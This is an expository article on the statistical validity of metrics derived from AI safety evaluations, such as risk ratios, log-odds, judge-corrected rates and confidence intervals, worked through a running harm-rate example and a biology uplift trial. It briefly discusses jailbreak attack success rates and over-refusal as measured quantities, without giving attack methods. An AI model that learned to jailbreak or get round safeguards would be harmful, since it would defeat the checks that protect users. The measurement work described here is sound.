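# Statistical validity of ratios, log-odds and other derived metrics in AI safety evaluation

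## Measured rates and the numbers computed from them

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model behaves badly on a set of test prompts. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of answers that were harmful or the share of requests that the model refused. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers then compute other numbers from these rates. For example, they report that a new model gives half as many harmful answers as its predecessor, or that a persistent user has a one-in-four chance of getting a harmful answer within ten tries. Here, the measured rates are called base rates, and the numbers computed from them are called derived metrics.

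### From prompts to a rate

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes an evaluation protocol as a set of decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its outputs. The guide deals mostly with capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but a safety evaluation involves the same decisions. An item might be a request for help building a phishing website. The model receives it under fixed settings, such as a temperature (which controls how random its answers are), and a judge labels the model's output harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check any automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

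In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. The observed share of harmful responses is the number of ones divided by the number of prompts. The harm rate is the probability that the judge labels the model's response harmful on a prompt from a stated set.

The rate at which a model complies with a set of prompts may be counted accurately, but it is a poor guide to how often the model breaks a usage policy if many of the prompts don't clearly ask for something the policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political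 activities", they found one where compliance would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline cases and two where it clearly would not.

The refusal rate is the probability that a model declines a prompt from a stated set. A higher rate is better when the requests are harmful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to jailbreak it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing a harmless request is a failure, which Anthropic calls over-refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero, which is one reason to report both kinds of failure together. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports both and describes an improvement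 over GPT-5.6 Sol on each.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate is a share of harmful goals, not of attacks. An attacker who makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and reaches 60 of the goals at least once, has a success rate of 60% even if 4,900 of the 5,000 attempts fail. The rate therefore has to be reported with the rule for counting success. In one comparison they examined, a jailbreak method scored 0.89 on the model Llama 2 13B Chat and a rival method scored 0.31. The original study had sampled 392 answers per goal for the higher-scoring method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but had sampled only one answer per goal for the rival. The two figures estimate different quantities, so testing more goals would not make them comparable.

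### What the observed share estimates

This section uses one example throughout. An evaluator gives an old model 400 prompts, and a judge labels 12 of the answers harmful, a rate of 3%. For the new model, the judge labels 6 of 400 answers harmful, a rate of 1.5%.

These shares describe one run. An evaluator usually wants to know how the model behaves in general, which the observed share only estimates. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that when answers are randomly sampled, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

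An evaluation's estimand is the true quantity it is meant to estimate. Here it could be either of two quantities, and reports often leave the choice unstated. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to harm. If 3% of all prompts always draw a harmful answer from the old model and the rest never do, one run gives the exact rate on the fixed 400 prompts, and a second run would return the same 12 harmful answers. If instead every prompt has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, a second run on the same prompts could easily return 9 or 15. For the wider population of prompts, the uncertainty is the same in both cases, because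 the count would vary by the same amount across fresh batches of 400.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, chooses the wider population and treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite supply. The running example does the same and assumes independent draws, so its estimands are the two models' harm rates over all prompts of the kind the 400 represent. Readers of safety reports usually have these rates in mind, and the textbook formulas fit this case. NIST finds that the usual simple-average method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

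An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at the estimand. Here the rule is to divide the number of harmful labels by the number of prompts, which gives an estimate of 3% for the old model. Statisticians judge an estimator by how it would behave over many repetitions of the same evaluation.

Bias is the gap between the estimator's average over those repetitions and the estimand. If the old model's true harm rate is 3% and the judge makes no mistakes, the observed share averages 3% and its bias is zero. Some useful estimators are biased. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, discuss an adjustment that adds two successes and two failures to the data before computing the share. With a true rate of 3% and 400 prompts, the adjusted share averages 14/404, or about 3.47%, so its bias is nearly half a percentage point.

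An estimator is consistent if it converges on the estimand as the sample grows. The observed share is consistent by the law of large numbers. The adjusted share is biased but also consistent, because the four invented results have less effect as the number of prompts grows. With 40,000 prompts, the bias is only about 0.005 of a percentage point. A consistent estimator can therefore still be biased in evaluations of the size people actually run.

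The standard error is the typical spread of an estimate over repeated evaluations. For an observed share p̂ from n independent prompts it is approximately

√( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

This gives standard errors of 0.85 percentage points for the old model and 0.61 for the new one. The new model's standard error is smaller, but it is about 41% of the estimated rate, compared with 28% for the old model. With 10,000 prompts and the same 3% rate, the old model's standard error would fall to 0.17 points.

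### Intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method designed to contain the estimand in 95% of repeated evaluations. The simplest method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the old model and 0.3% to 2.7% for the new one.

A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, which can be calculated. For the simple method, coverage can fall well short of the intended 95%. Brown and colleagues found that, for a true rate of 0.5%, it drops from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592.

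The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers, so only a few results are at all likely when the rate is this low. With one harmful answer in 591, the interval reaches just above 0.5%, but with one in 592 it stops just below. About 15% of such evaluations produce exactly one harmful answer, and at 592 all of their intervals miss the true rate. This matters in practice because low rates are normal in safety testing.

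The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, behaves better. The simple method computes one standard error, from the observed share, and uses it everywhere. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate p in turn, computes the standard error that would hold if p were the truth, and keeps p if the observed share lies within z of those standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The condition at the two ends of the range is

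(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p) / n.

This is a quadratic equation in p, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, give the algebra in full. With x harmful answers in n prompts, the two solutions are

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [ z / (n + z²) ] × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ).

For the old model, x is 12 and n is 400. The Wilson interval's centre is 13.92/403.84, or 3.45%, and its half-width is 1.72 percentage points, so it runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. For the new model, the centre is 1.96% and the half-width is 1.27 points, giving an interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. Neither interval is symmetric around the observed share. The old model's interval extends 2.2 points above the observed 3% but only 1.3 points below it, which makes sense because a rate cannot fall below zero. Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage stays acceptably near 95% except when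 the true rate is very close to 0 or 1.

### The derived metrics

The same two rates can be reported as quite different changes. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This can correctly be described as a rise of 32.5 percentage points, a relative rise of 55%, or a 79% fall in the share of requests the model did not refuse.

The table below lists the derived metrics most common in safety work. In the formulas, p₀ is the old model's harm rate, p₁ is the new model's, and p is either one.

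| Derived metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | −1.5 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.50 |
| Percentage reduction | 100 × (1 − p₁/p₀) | 50% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 0.492 |
| Log-odds | ln[p/(1 − p)] | −3.48 (old), −4.18 (new) |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | for k = 10: 26.3% (old), 14.0% (new) |
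| Judge-corrected rate | (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) | needs the judge's error rates |
| Normalised gap | (a − b) / (c − b) | needs a floor and a ceiling |

The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, which for the old model is 12/388. At rates this low, the odds nearly equal the probability, so the odds ratio of 0.492 is close to the risk ratio of 0.50. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, the log-odds can take any value, which is convenient for statistical models.

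The formula for k attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of harm and that no attempt affects another. If so, the chance that all k answers are harmless is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The judge-corrected rate estimates the true rate of harmful outputs by adjusting for the judge's mistakes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, if the true rate is p, the share of outputs labeled harmful will on average be TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Setting this equal to the observed share q and solving for p gives the formula in the table. With a perfect judge, an observed rate of 3% stays 3%.

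A normalised gap is the distance of a score a above a floor b, divided by the distance from b to a ceiling c. A score of 70% between a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80% has a normalised gap of 0.5. The running example has only two rates and no natural choice for a third, so a normalised gap can't be computed for it.

Every value in the table is a plug-in estimate, calculated by putting estimated rates into a formula meant for the true ones. The formulas are exact for true rates, given their assumptions, but the evaluator has only the observed rates of 12 out of 400 and 6 out of 400. By chance, the new model could easily have given 8 harmful answers or 4 instead of 6, which would have changed the 50% reduction to 33% or 67%. The two observed rates are sound estimates in that they are consistent, are unbiased if the judge is right, and have Wilson intervals with roughly the stated coverage.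 Whether counts this small establish any reduction is a matter for the statistics of ratios, but first there is the more general question of whether a number computed from two such estimates is sound in the same ways.

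## When a function of an estimated rate inherits its reliability

If an estimated rate is consistent, a metric computed from it is also consistent at almost every true rate. The metric's standard error is the estimated rate's standard error multiplied by the formula's slope, which can be very large for rates near zero. If the estimated rate is unbiased, the metric is also unbiased when the formula is linear, as it is for the difference between two rates, but usually not otherwise.

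### Consistency

Because the observed share p̂ is consistent, its chance of missing p by more than any fixed margin falls to zero as the number of prompts grows. Statisticians write this as p̂ → p. The continuous mapping theorem extends the property to derived metrics. If a function f is continuous at p, then

p̂ → p implies f(p̂) → f(p).

If f is continuous at p, then for any margin ε there is a distance δ such that f(p̂) is within ε of f(p) whenever p̂ is within δ of p. Because p̂ is consistent, it is almost always within δ of p once the sample is large enough, so f(p̂) is almost always within ε of f(p). Van der Vaart (1995), in *Mathematische Statistiek*, states the theorem for any number of estimates at once, so it also covers metrics computed from two or three rates.

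The theorem requires continuity only at the true values, and most derived metrics fail to be continuous only where a rate is 0 or 1. If the true value of p₀ in the risk ratio p₁/p₀ is 0, the model with that rate never gives a harmful answer, and the estimated ratio stays undefined however many prompts the evaluator adds. Log-odds have no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1.

The failure is harder to see when the denominator is a difference between two estimated rates. If a judge is no better than chance, its true and false positive rates are equal, but their estimates will usually differ slightly. Dividing by that small random difference gives a number that may look reasonable but does not converge as the sample grows.

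Pass marks also create discontinuities. *Transformations* (Breheny, 2025) gives the example of a function that equals 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. An estimate can get closer and closer to 0 without reaching it, and the function's value will stay at 1. Suppose a developer passes any model with a harm rate of 3% or less. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% should pass, but it will fail about half of its evaluations, even with a million prompts in each.

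A consistent estimator may have no expected value. If the new model's true harm rate is 1.5%, about one evaluation in 420 will find no harmful answers among 400 prompts, and any metric that divides by the new model's rate will then be undefined. Foppa and Dahlgren (2021) make this point about the odds ratio in *Revisiting Bias in Odds Ratios*.

### Precision and the delta method

A smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The first-order Taylor expansion uses this fact to approximate f near the true rate:

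f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(p̂ − p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The only random quantity on the right is p̂, so the spread of f(p̂) is roughly the spread of p̂ multiplied by the size of the slope:

standard error of f(p̂) ≈ |f′(p)| × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

This is the delta method. In practice, the evaluator puts p̂ in place of the unknown p.

The full theorem gives the shape of the distribution of f(p̂) as well as its spread. By the central limit theorem, √n(p̂ − p) approaches a normal distribution with variance p(1 − p), so √n(f(p̂) − f(p)) approaches a normal distribution with variance f′(p)² p(1 − p). The error in the straight-line approximation to f shrinks faster than p̂ − p, so it vanishes in the limit even after multiplication by √n.

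The theorem requires f to have a derivative at the true value, and that derivative should not be zero. Breheny's example is the square of an average. When the true average is zero, the derivative is zero, so the delta method gives a standard error of zero even though the estimate still varies from sample to sample.

The natural logarithm shows how a steep slope magnifies error. Its slope at p is 1/p, which is 2 for a rate of 50% and 67 for a rate of 1.5%. An error of half a percentage point changes the logarithm by about 0.01 at 50%. At 1.5% it changes the logarithm by 0.29 or 0.41, depending on the direction of the error. Lecture slides from the University of South Carolina's *Delta Method for Confidence Interval* work out the resulting standard error:

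(1/p̂) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ) = √( (1 − p̂) / (n p̂) ).

The standard error of the logarithm of the rate is 0.28 for the old model and 0.41 for the new one. Each figure equals the rate's standard error divided by the rate, because a small change in the logarithm corresponds to a proportional change in the rate.

In the formula, n p̂ is the number of harmful answers. For rare harms, 1 − p̂ is close to 1, so the standard error of the logarithm is close to one divided by the square root of that count. For a given count, the number of prompts hardly matters. Twelve harmful answers in 40,000 prompts would give a standard error of 0.29, slightly larger than twelve in 400 would give.

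For a function of two rates, the expansion has one slope for each. If a is the slope of f with respect to p₁ and b is its slope with respect to p₀, then

variance of f(p̂₁, p̂₀) ≈ a² Var(p̂₁) + b² Var(p̂₀) + 2ab Cov(p̂₁, p̂₀).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The covariance measures how much the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, and it is zero if the models answer separate random samples of prompts. For the difference p₁ − p₀, the slopes are 1 and −1, which gives a standard error of 1.05 percentage points for an observed fall of 1.5 points. The variance formula is exact in this case because a difference is a linear function of the two rates.

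Leaving out the covariance can make an interval too wide or too narrow. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) applies the delta method to composite scores built from several metrics measured on the same test sample. It estimates the covariances by resampling the test items and compares the interval's width with and without the covariances.

The delta method also works for a function of several estimated rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the judge-corrected rate, which depends on the observed share and the judge's estimated true positive and false positive rates. The slope of the corrected rate with respect to each of these three estimates has the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in its denominator. If that difference is 0.8, the correction multiplies the sampling error of the observed share by 1.25, and if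 it is 0.2, by 5. *KBF* (2026), which describes a way to audit language models behind an interface, also uses a delta-method interval for a ratio and requires, among other conditions, that the denominator be sufficiently far from zero.

The delta-method approximation can fail badly in small samples. Guillot (2017), in *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*, simulated ratios of lethal doses from toxicity experiments. With three batches of ten animals at each dose, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true ratio only 75% to 92% of the time. The curvature of the ratio was only part of the cause, because Guillot also estimated each standard error from just three batches and did not allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

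For a single rate, an evaluator can often avoid the approximation by applying f to the two ends of an interval for p. This works if f only rises or only falls as p increases. The new interval then contains f(p) exactly when the old one contains p, so both have the same coverage. For example, the new model's Wilson interval of 0.7% to 3.2% becomes an interval of −4.98 to −3.43 for the logarithm of its harm rate.

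### Bias and curvature

If the new model's true rate is 1.5%, an estimate one standard error too high raises the logarithm by 0.34, and one equally far below the true rate lowers it by 0.52. Equal errors in the rate therefore don't cancel in the logarithm, which is too low on average.

The next term of the Taylor expansion measures this effect:

f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½ f″(p)(p̂ − p)²,

where f″(p) is the second derivative, which measures how sharply f curves. Over repeated evaluations, p̂ − p averages zero because p̂ is unbiased, and (p̂ − p)² averages the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/n. This leaves

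bias of f(p̂) ≈ ½ f″(p) × p(1 − p) / n.

A linear function has no curvature, so its bias is zero.

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias without approximation. If a function f is convex (curves upward, as 1/p does), the average of f(p̂) is at least f of the average of p̂. If f is concave (curves downward), the average of f(p̂) is at most f of the average of p̂. Guillot uses the inequality to show that the ratio of two independent, unbiased estimates tends to overestimate the true ratio. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is a concave function of p, so the plug-in estimate understates it on average, though only by about a quarter of a percentage point when the true rate is 3% and there are 400 prompts.

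The bias formula is exact for the square of a rate, because the expansion ends at the second-order term. If attempts are independent, p² is the chance that two attempts both produce harm, which is 0.090% for p = 3%. The second derivative is 2, so the bias is p(1 − p)/n. With 400 prompts, the plug-in estimate averages 0.097%, about 8% too high.

Bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of prompts cuts the bias to a quarter and the standard error to a half. For the logarithm of a 1.5% harm rate, the formulas give:

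| Prompts | Expected harmful answers | Standard error | Bias | Bias as a share of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6 | 0.405 | −0.082 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 24 | 0.203 | −0.021 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 600 | 0.041 | −0.001 | 2% |

Strictly, the logarithm has no finite average, because the count of harmful answers can be zero. If the evaluator leaves out the rare runs with no harmful answers, the true bias with 400 prompts is about −0.09, close to the figure in the table. A bias one-fifth the size of the standard error increases the typical total error by about 2%, so it is usually a minor problem for a single metric.

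Foppa and Dahlgren found the same pattern when they simulated odds ratios with a true value of 2, discarding the few datasets with a zero in the denominator. The estimates averaged 3.16 when one of the two counts in the denominator had an expected value of 5, 2.20 when it was 20, and 2.04 when it was 100. Raising the expected count fivefold, from 20 to 100, cut the excess over the true value to a fifth.

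Bias becomes more serious when an evaluator averages many estimates that are each based on few harmful answers. Suppose a test has 100 categories of 400 prompts, each with a true harm rate of 1.5%, and the evaluator averages the logarithms of the 100 estimated rates. Averaging cuts the standard error to about a tenth of a single category's but leaves the bias of −0.09 unchanged. The bias is then about twice the standard error, so a 95% interval around the average misses the true value about half the time. The bias is negligible if the evaluator instead takes the logarithm of the overall rate, which is based on about 600 harmful answers in 40,000 prompts.

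*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that if individual estimates are imperfect, there is always some function of them whose average stays wrong however many estimates are included. The proof uses the squared distance between each estimate and its true value. The correct average is zero, but squares can't be negative, so errors in the estimates always push the average above zero.

### When no unbiased estimator exists

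A better formula can sometimes remove the bias entirely, but many common metrics have no unbiased estimator when the number of prompts is fixed.

Let T be any statistic computed from n independent yes-or-no results. A particular sequence with j harmful answers has probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. To find the average of T, multiply its value for each possible sequence by that sequence's probability, then add up the results. Grouping the sequences by their number of harmful answers gives

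E[T] = s₀(1 − p)ⁿ + s₁p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + sₙpⁿ,

where sⱼ is the sum of T over all sequences with j harmful answers. These sums do not depend on p, and every term is a polynomial in p of degree n. The average of T is therefore a polynomial in p of degree at most n.

An estimator of a metric is unbiased if its average equals the metric for every value of p. When the number of independent trials is fixed, that average is a polynomial in p. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches zero, but 1/p and the log-odds do not, so neither has an unbiased estimator. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) gives the same argument for the odds. Some metrics that stay finite also have no unbiased estimator. *V-ECE* (2026), which concerns how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, shows this for the distance between a rate and one-half, because its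 graph has a sharp corner, which a polynomial's graph cannot have.

*V-ECE* also proves the converse, a classical result that it credits to Paul Halmos in 1946: every polynomial of degree n or less does have an unbiased estimator. For the power pᵏ, *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the formula

x(x − 1)…(x − k + 1) / [ n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) ],

where x is the number of harmful answers. This is the share of all ordered selections of k different answers in which every answer is harmful. For the old model and k = 2, it gives (12 × 11)/(400 × 399), or 0.083%, compared with a plug-in estimate of 0.090%. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimator exists when k is at most n. With 400 prompts, there is one for 400 attempts but none for 401.

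Unbiased estimates can take impossible values. For example, any unbiased estimator of the squared gap between two models' harm rates must sometimes be negative. An argument in *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) can be adapted to show this. If an unbiased estimator were never negative, it would have to average zero when the two rates are equal, so it would equal zero for every possible set of results. It would then also equal zero when the rates differ, which would make it biased. A slightly biased estimate may be more useful than one that is sometimes negative.

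The impossibility results assume that the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in advance. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) instead describes a procedure that samples until a set number of events has occurred. If collecting r harmful answers takes N answers in total, N/r is an unbiased estimate of 1/p. To estimate the log-odds, the procedure collects r harmful answers, then starts again and collects r harmless ones. Setting r to 27 keeps the typical error of the log-odds below 0.2 whatever the true rate, but the procedure then needs 27/[p(1 − p)] answers on average, or about 1,830 for a rate of 1.5%.

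### Checking a derived metric

Four checks help show how far a derived metric keeps the reliability of its rates:

1. Continuity: look for any rate at which the formula divides by zero, takes the logarithm of zero or jumps.
2. Distance from the boundary: count how many standard errors separate the estimate from the nearest such rate.
3. Curvature: move the estimated rate up and down by one standard error and compare the two changes in the metric. If they differ noticeably, the delta method is only a rough guide and there may be some bias.
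4. Expected count: multiply the number of prompts by the rate to see how many harmful answers the metric depends on.

The table applies these checks to two metrics computed from the new model's 6 harmful answers in 400.

| Check | Chance of harm in ten attempts | Logarithm of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Continuous at every rate | Undefined at zero |
| Distance from the boundary | No problem rate to avoid | 2.5 standard errors from zero |
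| Change when the rate moves up or down one standard error | +5.2 or −5.5 percentage points | +0.34 or −0.52 |
| Expected harmful answers | About 6 | About 6 |

The ten-attempt figure does well on the first three checks because its formula is nearly linear over the relevant range. But it still depends on only about six harmful answers. If the true rate were 1.5%, a count from 2 to 11 harmful answers would be unsurprising, and the ten-attempt figure would then range from 5% to 24%.

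## Ratios of harm rates

In the running example, the new model's harm rate is half the old model's, so the risk ratio is 0.5. But both rates are based on small counts, so the data are compatible with anything from an 81% reduction to a 32% increase.

### The standard error of a log risk ratio

Statisticians usually work out the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. On the log scale, halving and doubling are the same distance from no change (−0.69 and +0.69), and division becomes subtraction:

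ln(p̂₁/p̂₀) = ln p̂₁ − ln p̂₀.

The delta-method variance of ln p̂, (1 − p̂)/(np̂), equals 1/x − 1/n, where x is the harmful count. The variances of two independent estimates add, so the standard error of the log risk ratio is

√( 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀ ).

In the example, the standard error is √(1/6 − 1/400 + 1/12 − 1/400), or 0.495. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1.663 and 0.277. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 0.19 to 1.32 for the ratio. The interval includes 1, so the evaluation does not establish that the new model is less harmful. The formula assumes that the models answered separate samples of prompts, and it is undefined if either harmful count is zero.

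As with the logarithm of a single rate, the precision depends almost entirely on the counts of harmful responses. They contribute 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25 to the variance, and the terms for the number of prompts subtract only 0.005. The table shows the interval for an observed ratio of 0.5 in four evaluations.

| Prompts per model | Harmful answers (new, old) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
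| 400 | 6, 12 | 0.19 to 1.32 |
| 40,000 | 6, 12 | 0.19 to 1.33 |
| 1,600 | 24, 48 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 150, 300 | 0.41 to 0.61 |

Extra prompts narrow the confidence interval for a ratio of harm rates only if they produce more harmful answers. An evaluator can use expected harm rates to estimate how many prompts are needed. If the true rates are 3% and 1.5%, the variance of the log ratio is about 98/n, where n is the number of prompts per model. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes 1, the true log ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires an n of roughly 1,600.

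The smaller count of harmful answers limits the ratio's precision most. If the evaluator gave the old model 4,000 prompts and found 120 harmful answers, but still had only 6 in 400 from the new model, the interval would shrink to 0.22 to 1.13, which includes 1.

### Bias from a noisy denominator

When the old model's harm rate is the denominator, underestimating it changes the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount, so these errors do not cancel out on average. If the new model gives 6 harmful answers and the old one gives 12, the ratio is 0.5. Four fewer from the old model would raise the ratio to 0.75, while four more would lower it only to 0.375.

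The second-order bias formula puts a size on this. For f(p) = 1/p, the second derivative is 2/p³, so

bias of 1/p̂ ≈ ½ × (2/p³) × p(1 − p)/n = (1 − p)/(np²).

The bias is (1 − p)/(np) as a share of the true value 1/p. With 12 expected harmful answers at a rate of 3%, that is 0.97/12, or about 8%. The numerator is unbiased and independent of the denominator, so the estimated ratio is also about 8% too high on average. If the true ratio were 0.5, the estimate would average 0.54, so a 50% reduction would look like 46%. Including later terms of the expansion brings the bias closer to 10%.

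Inverting the ratio increases the bias, because the denominator then has only 6 expected harmful answers. By the same formula, if the old model is twice as harmful as the new one, the estimated ratio would average about 2.3. The log ratio is less biased, only about 0.04 too low, because the biases of its two terms partly cancel. All of these biases are small compared with the sampling error of a single comparison, but averaging ratios from many small tests would not remove them.

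### Koopman and Fieller intervals

The Koopman score interval, which P. A. R. Koopman published in 1984, applies Wilson's idea to a ratio. It takes each candidate ratio θ in turn and finds the pair of rates, p̃₀ and p̃₁ = θp̃₀, under which the observed counts are most likely. It keeps θ if

(x₁ − n₁p̃₁)² / [n₁p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)] + (x₀ − n₀p̃₀)² / [n₀p̃₀(1 − p̃₀)] ≤ 3.84.

Each term is the squared difference between an observed and an expected count, divided by the variance the count would have if θ were the true value. The limit of 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

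To test a ratio of 1 in the running example, the method assigns both models the overall rate of 18/800, or 2.25%, which gives an expected count of 9 harmful answers for each. The two terms are each about 1.02, and their sum of 2.05 is below 3.84, so the interval includes 1. Repeating the test for other ratios gives an interval of 0.20 to 1.27, slightly narrower than the log method's.

Edgar Fieller's method also works for ratios of averages, such as test scores, where there are no counts of successes. If θ is the true ratio, then p̂₁ − θp̂₀ averages zero, and its variance is V₁ + θ²V₀, where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the two estimates. Fieller's interval contains every θ for which

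(p̂₁ − θp̂₀)² ≤ 3.84 × (V₁ + θ²V₀).

Collecting the powers of θ gives a quadratic inequality:

(p̂₀² − 3.84V₀)θ² − 2p̂₁p̂₀θ + (p̂₁² − 3.84V₁) ≤ 0.

In the running example, Fieller's method gives an interval from 0.10 to 1.35. The lower limit is much lower than Koopman's because Fieller's method treats the observed rates as normally distributed and uses their observed standard errors for every ratio tested.

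The interval is bounded only if the coefficient of θ² is positive, which means the denominator has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For rare harms, that takes at least four harmful answers from the model in the denominator. If the old model had given 3 harmful answers in 400 and the new one 6, the interval would contain every ratio from 0.36 upwards. If the old model had given 2 and the new one 1, it would contain every possible ratio.

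An unbounded interval is a reasonable result when the data are consistent with a denominator of zero, because they then set no upper limit on the ratio. A method that always returned a finite interval would miss the true ratio too often for some very small denominators.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Risk ratios also appear in studies of uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have access to an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

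The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked with harmless materials and without human guidance on five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

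Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded. The table gives the Koopman intervals that Hong and colleagues report. The counts for single tasks follow from their published differences and ratios. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | AI group (of 77) | Internet group (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
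| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Precision differs widely between outcomes, even with the same 153 people. The upper confidence limit is 1.7 times the lower one for cell culture, which had 95 successes, and 11 times the lower one for the main outcome, which had nine. Group size matters for cell culture because more than half of each group succeeded, so the −1/n terms in the standard-error formula reduce the variance by about 60%.

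The trial had far fewer successes than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To use more of the data, they fitted a hierarchical model after seeing the results. It covers all five tasks and has the form

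log-odds of success = difficulty of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task.

The model treats the five AI effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its average and spread. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore depends partly on results from the other tasks. The AI group did slightly worse on molecular cloning, for example, but the model shifts the estimated effect for that task towards the effects for tasks where the AI group did better.

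The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the sequence of three core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a hypothetical new task of the same kind (0.74 to 2.62). A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right. Under the same assumptions, the probability that AI helps is 78% for the core sequence and 86% for the new task.

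For the same outcome, the direct estimate is below 1 (0.79) and the model's estimate is above 1 (1.32). The direct estimate depends on nine people, and two more successes in the AI group would have moved it to 1.18. The model uses 279 successes across the five tasks, and the AI group did better on four of them. On the log scale, the two estimates differ by 0.51, which is less than the direct estimate's standard error of 0.65, so chance can easily explain the disagreement.

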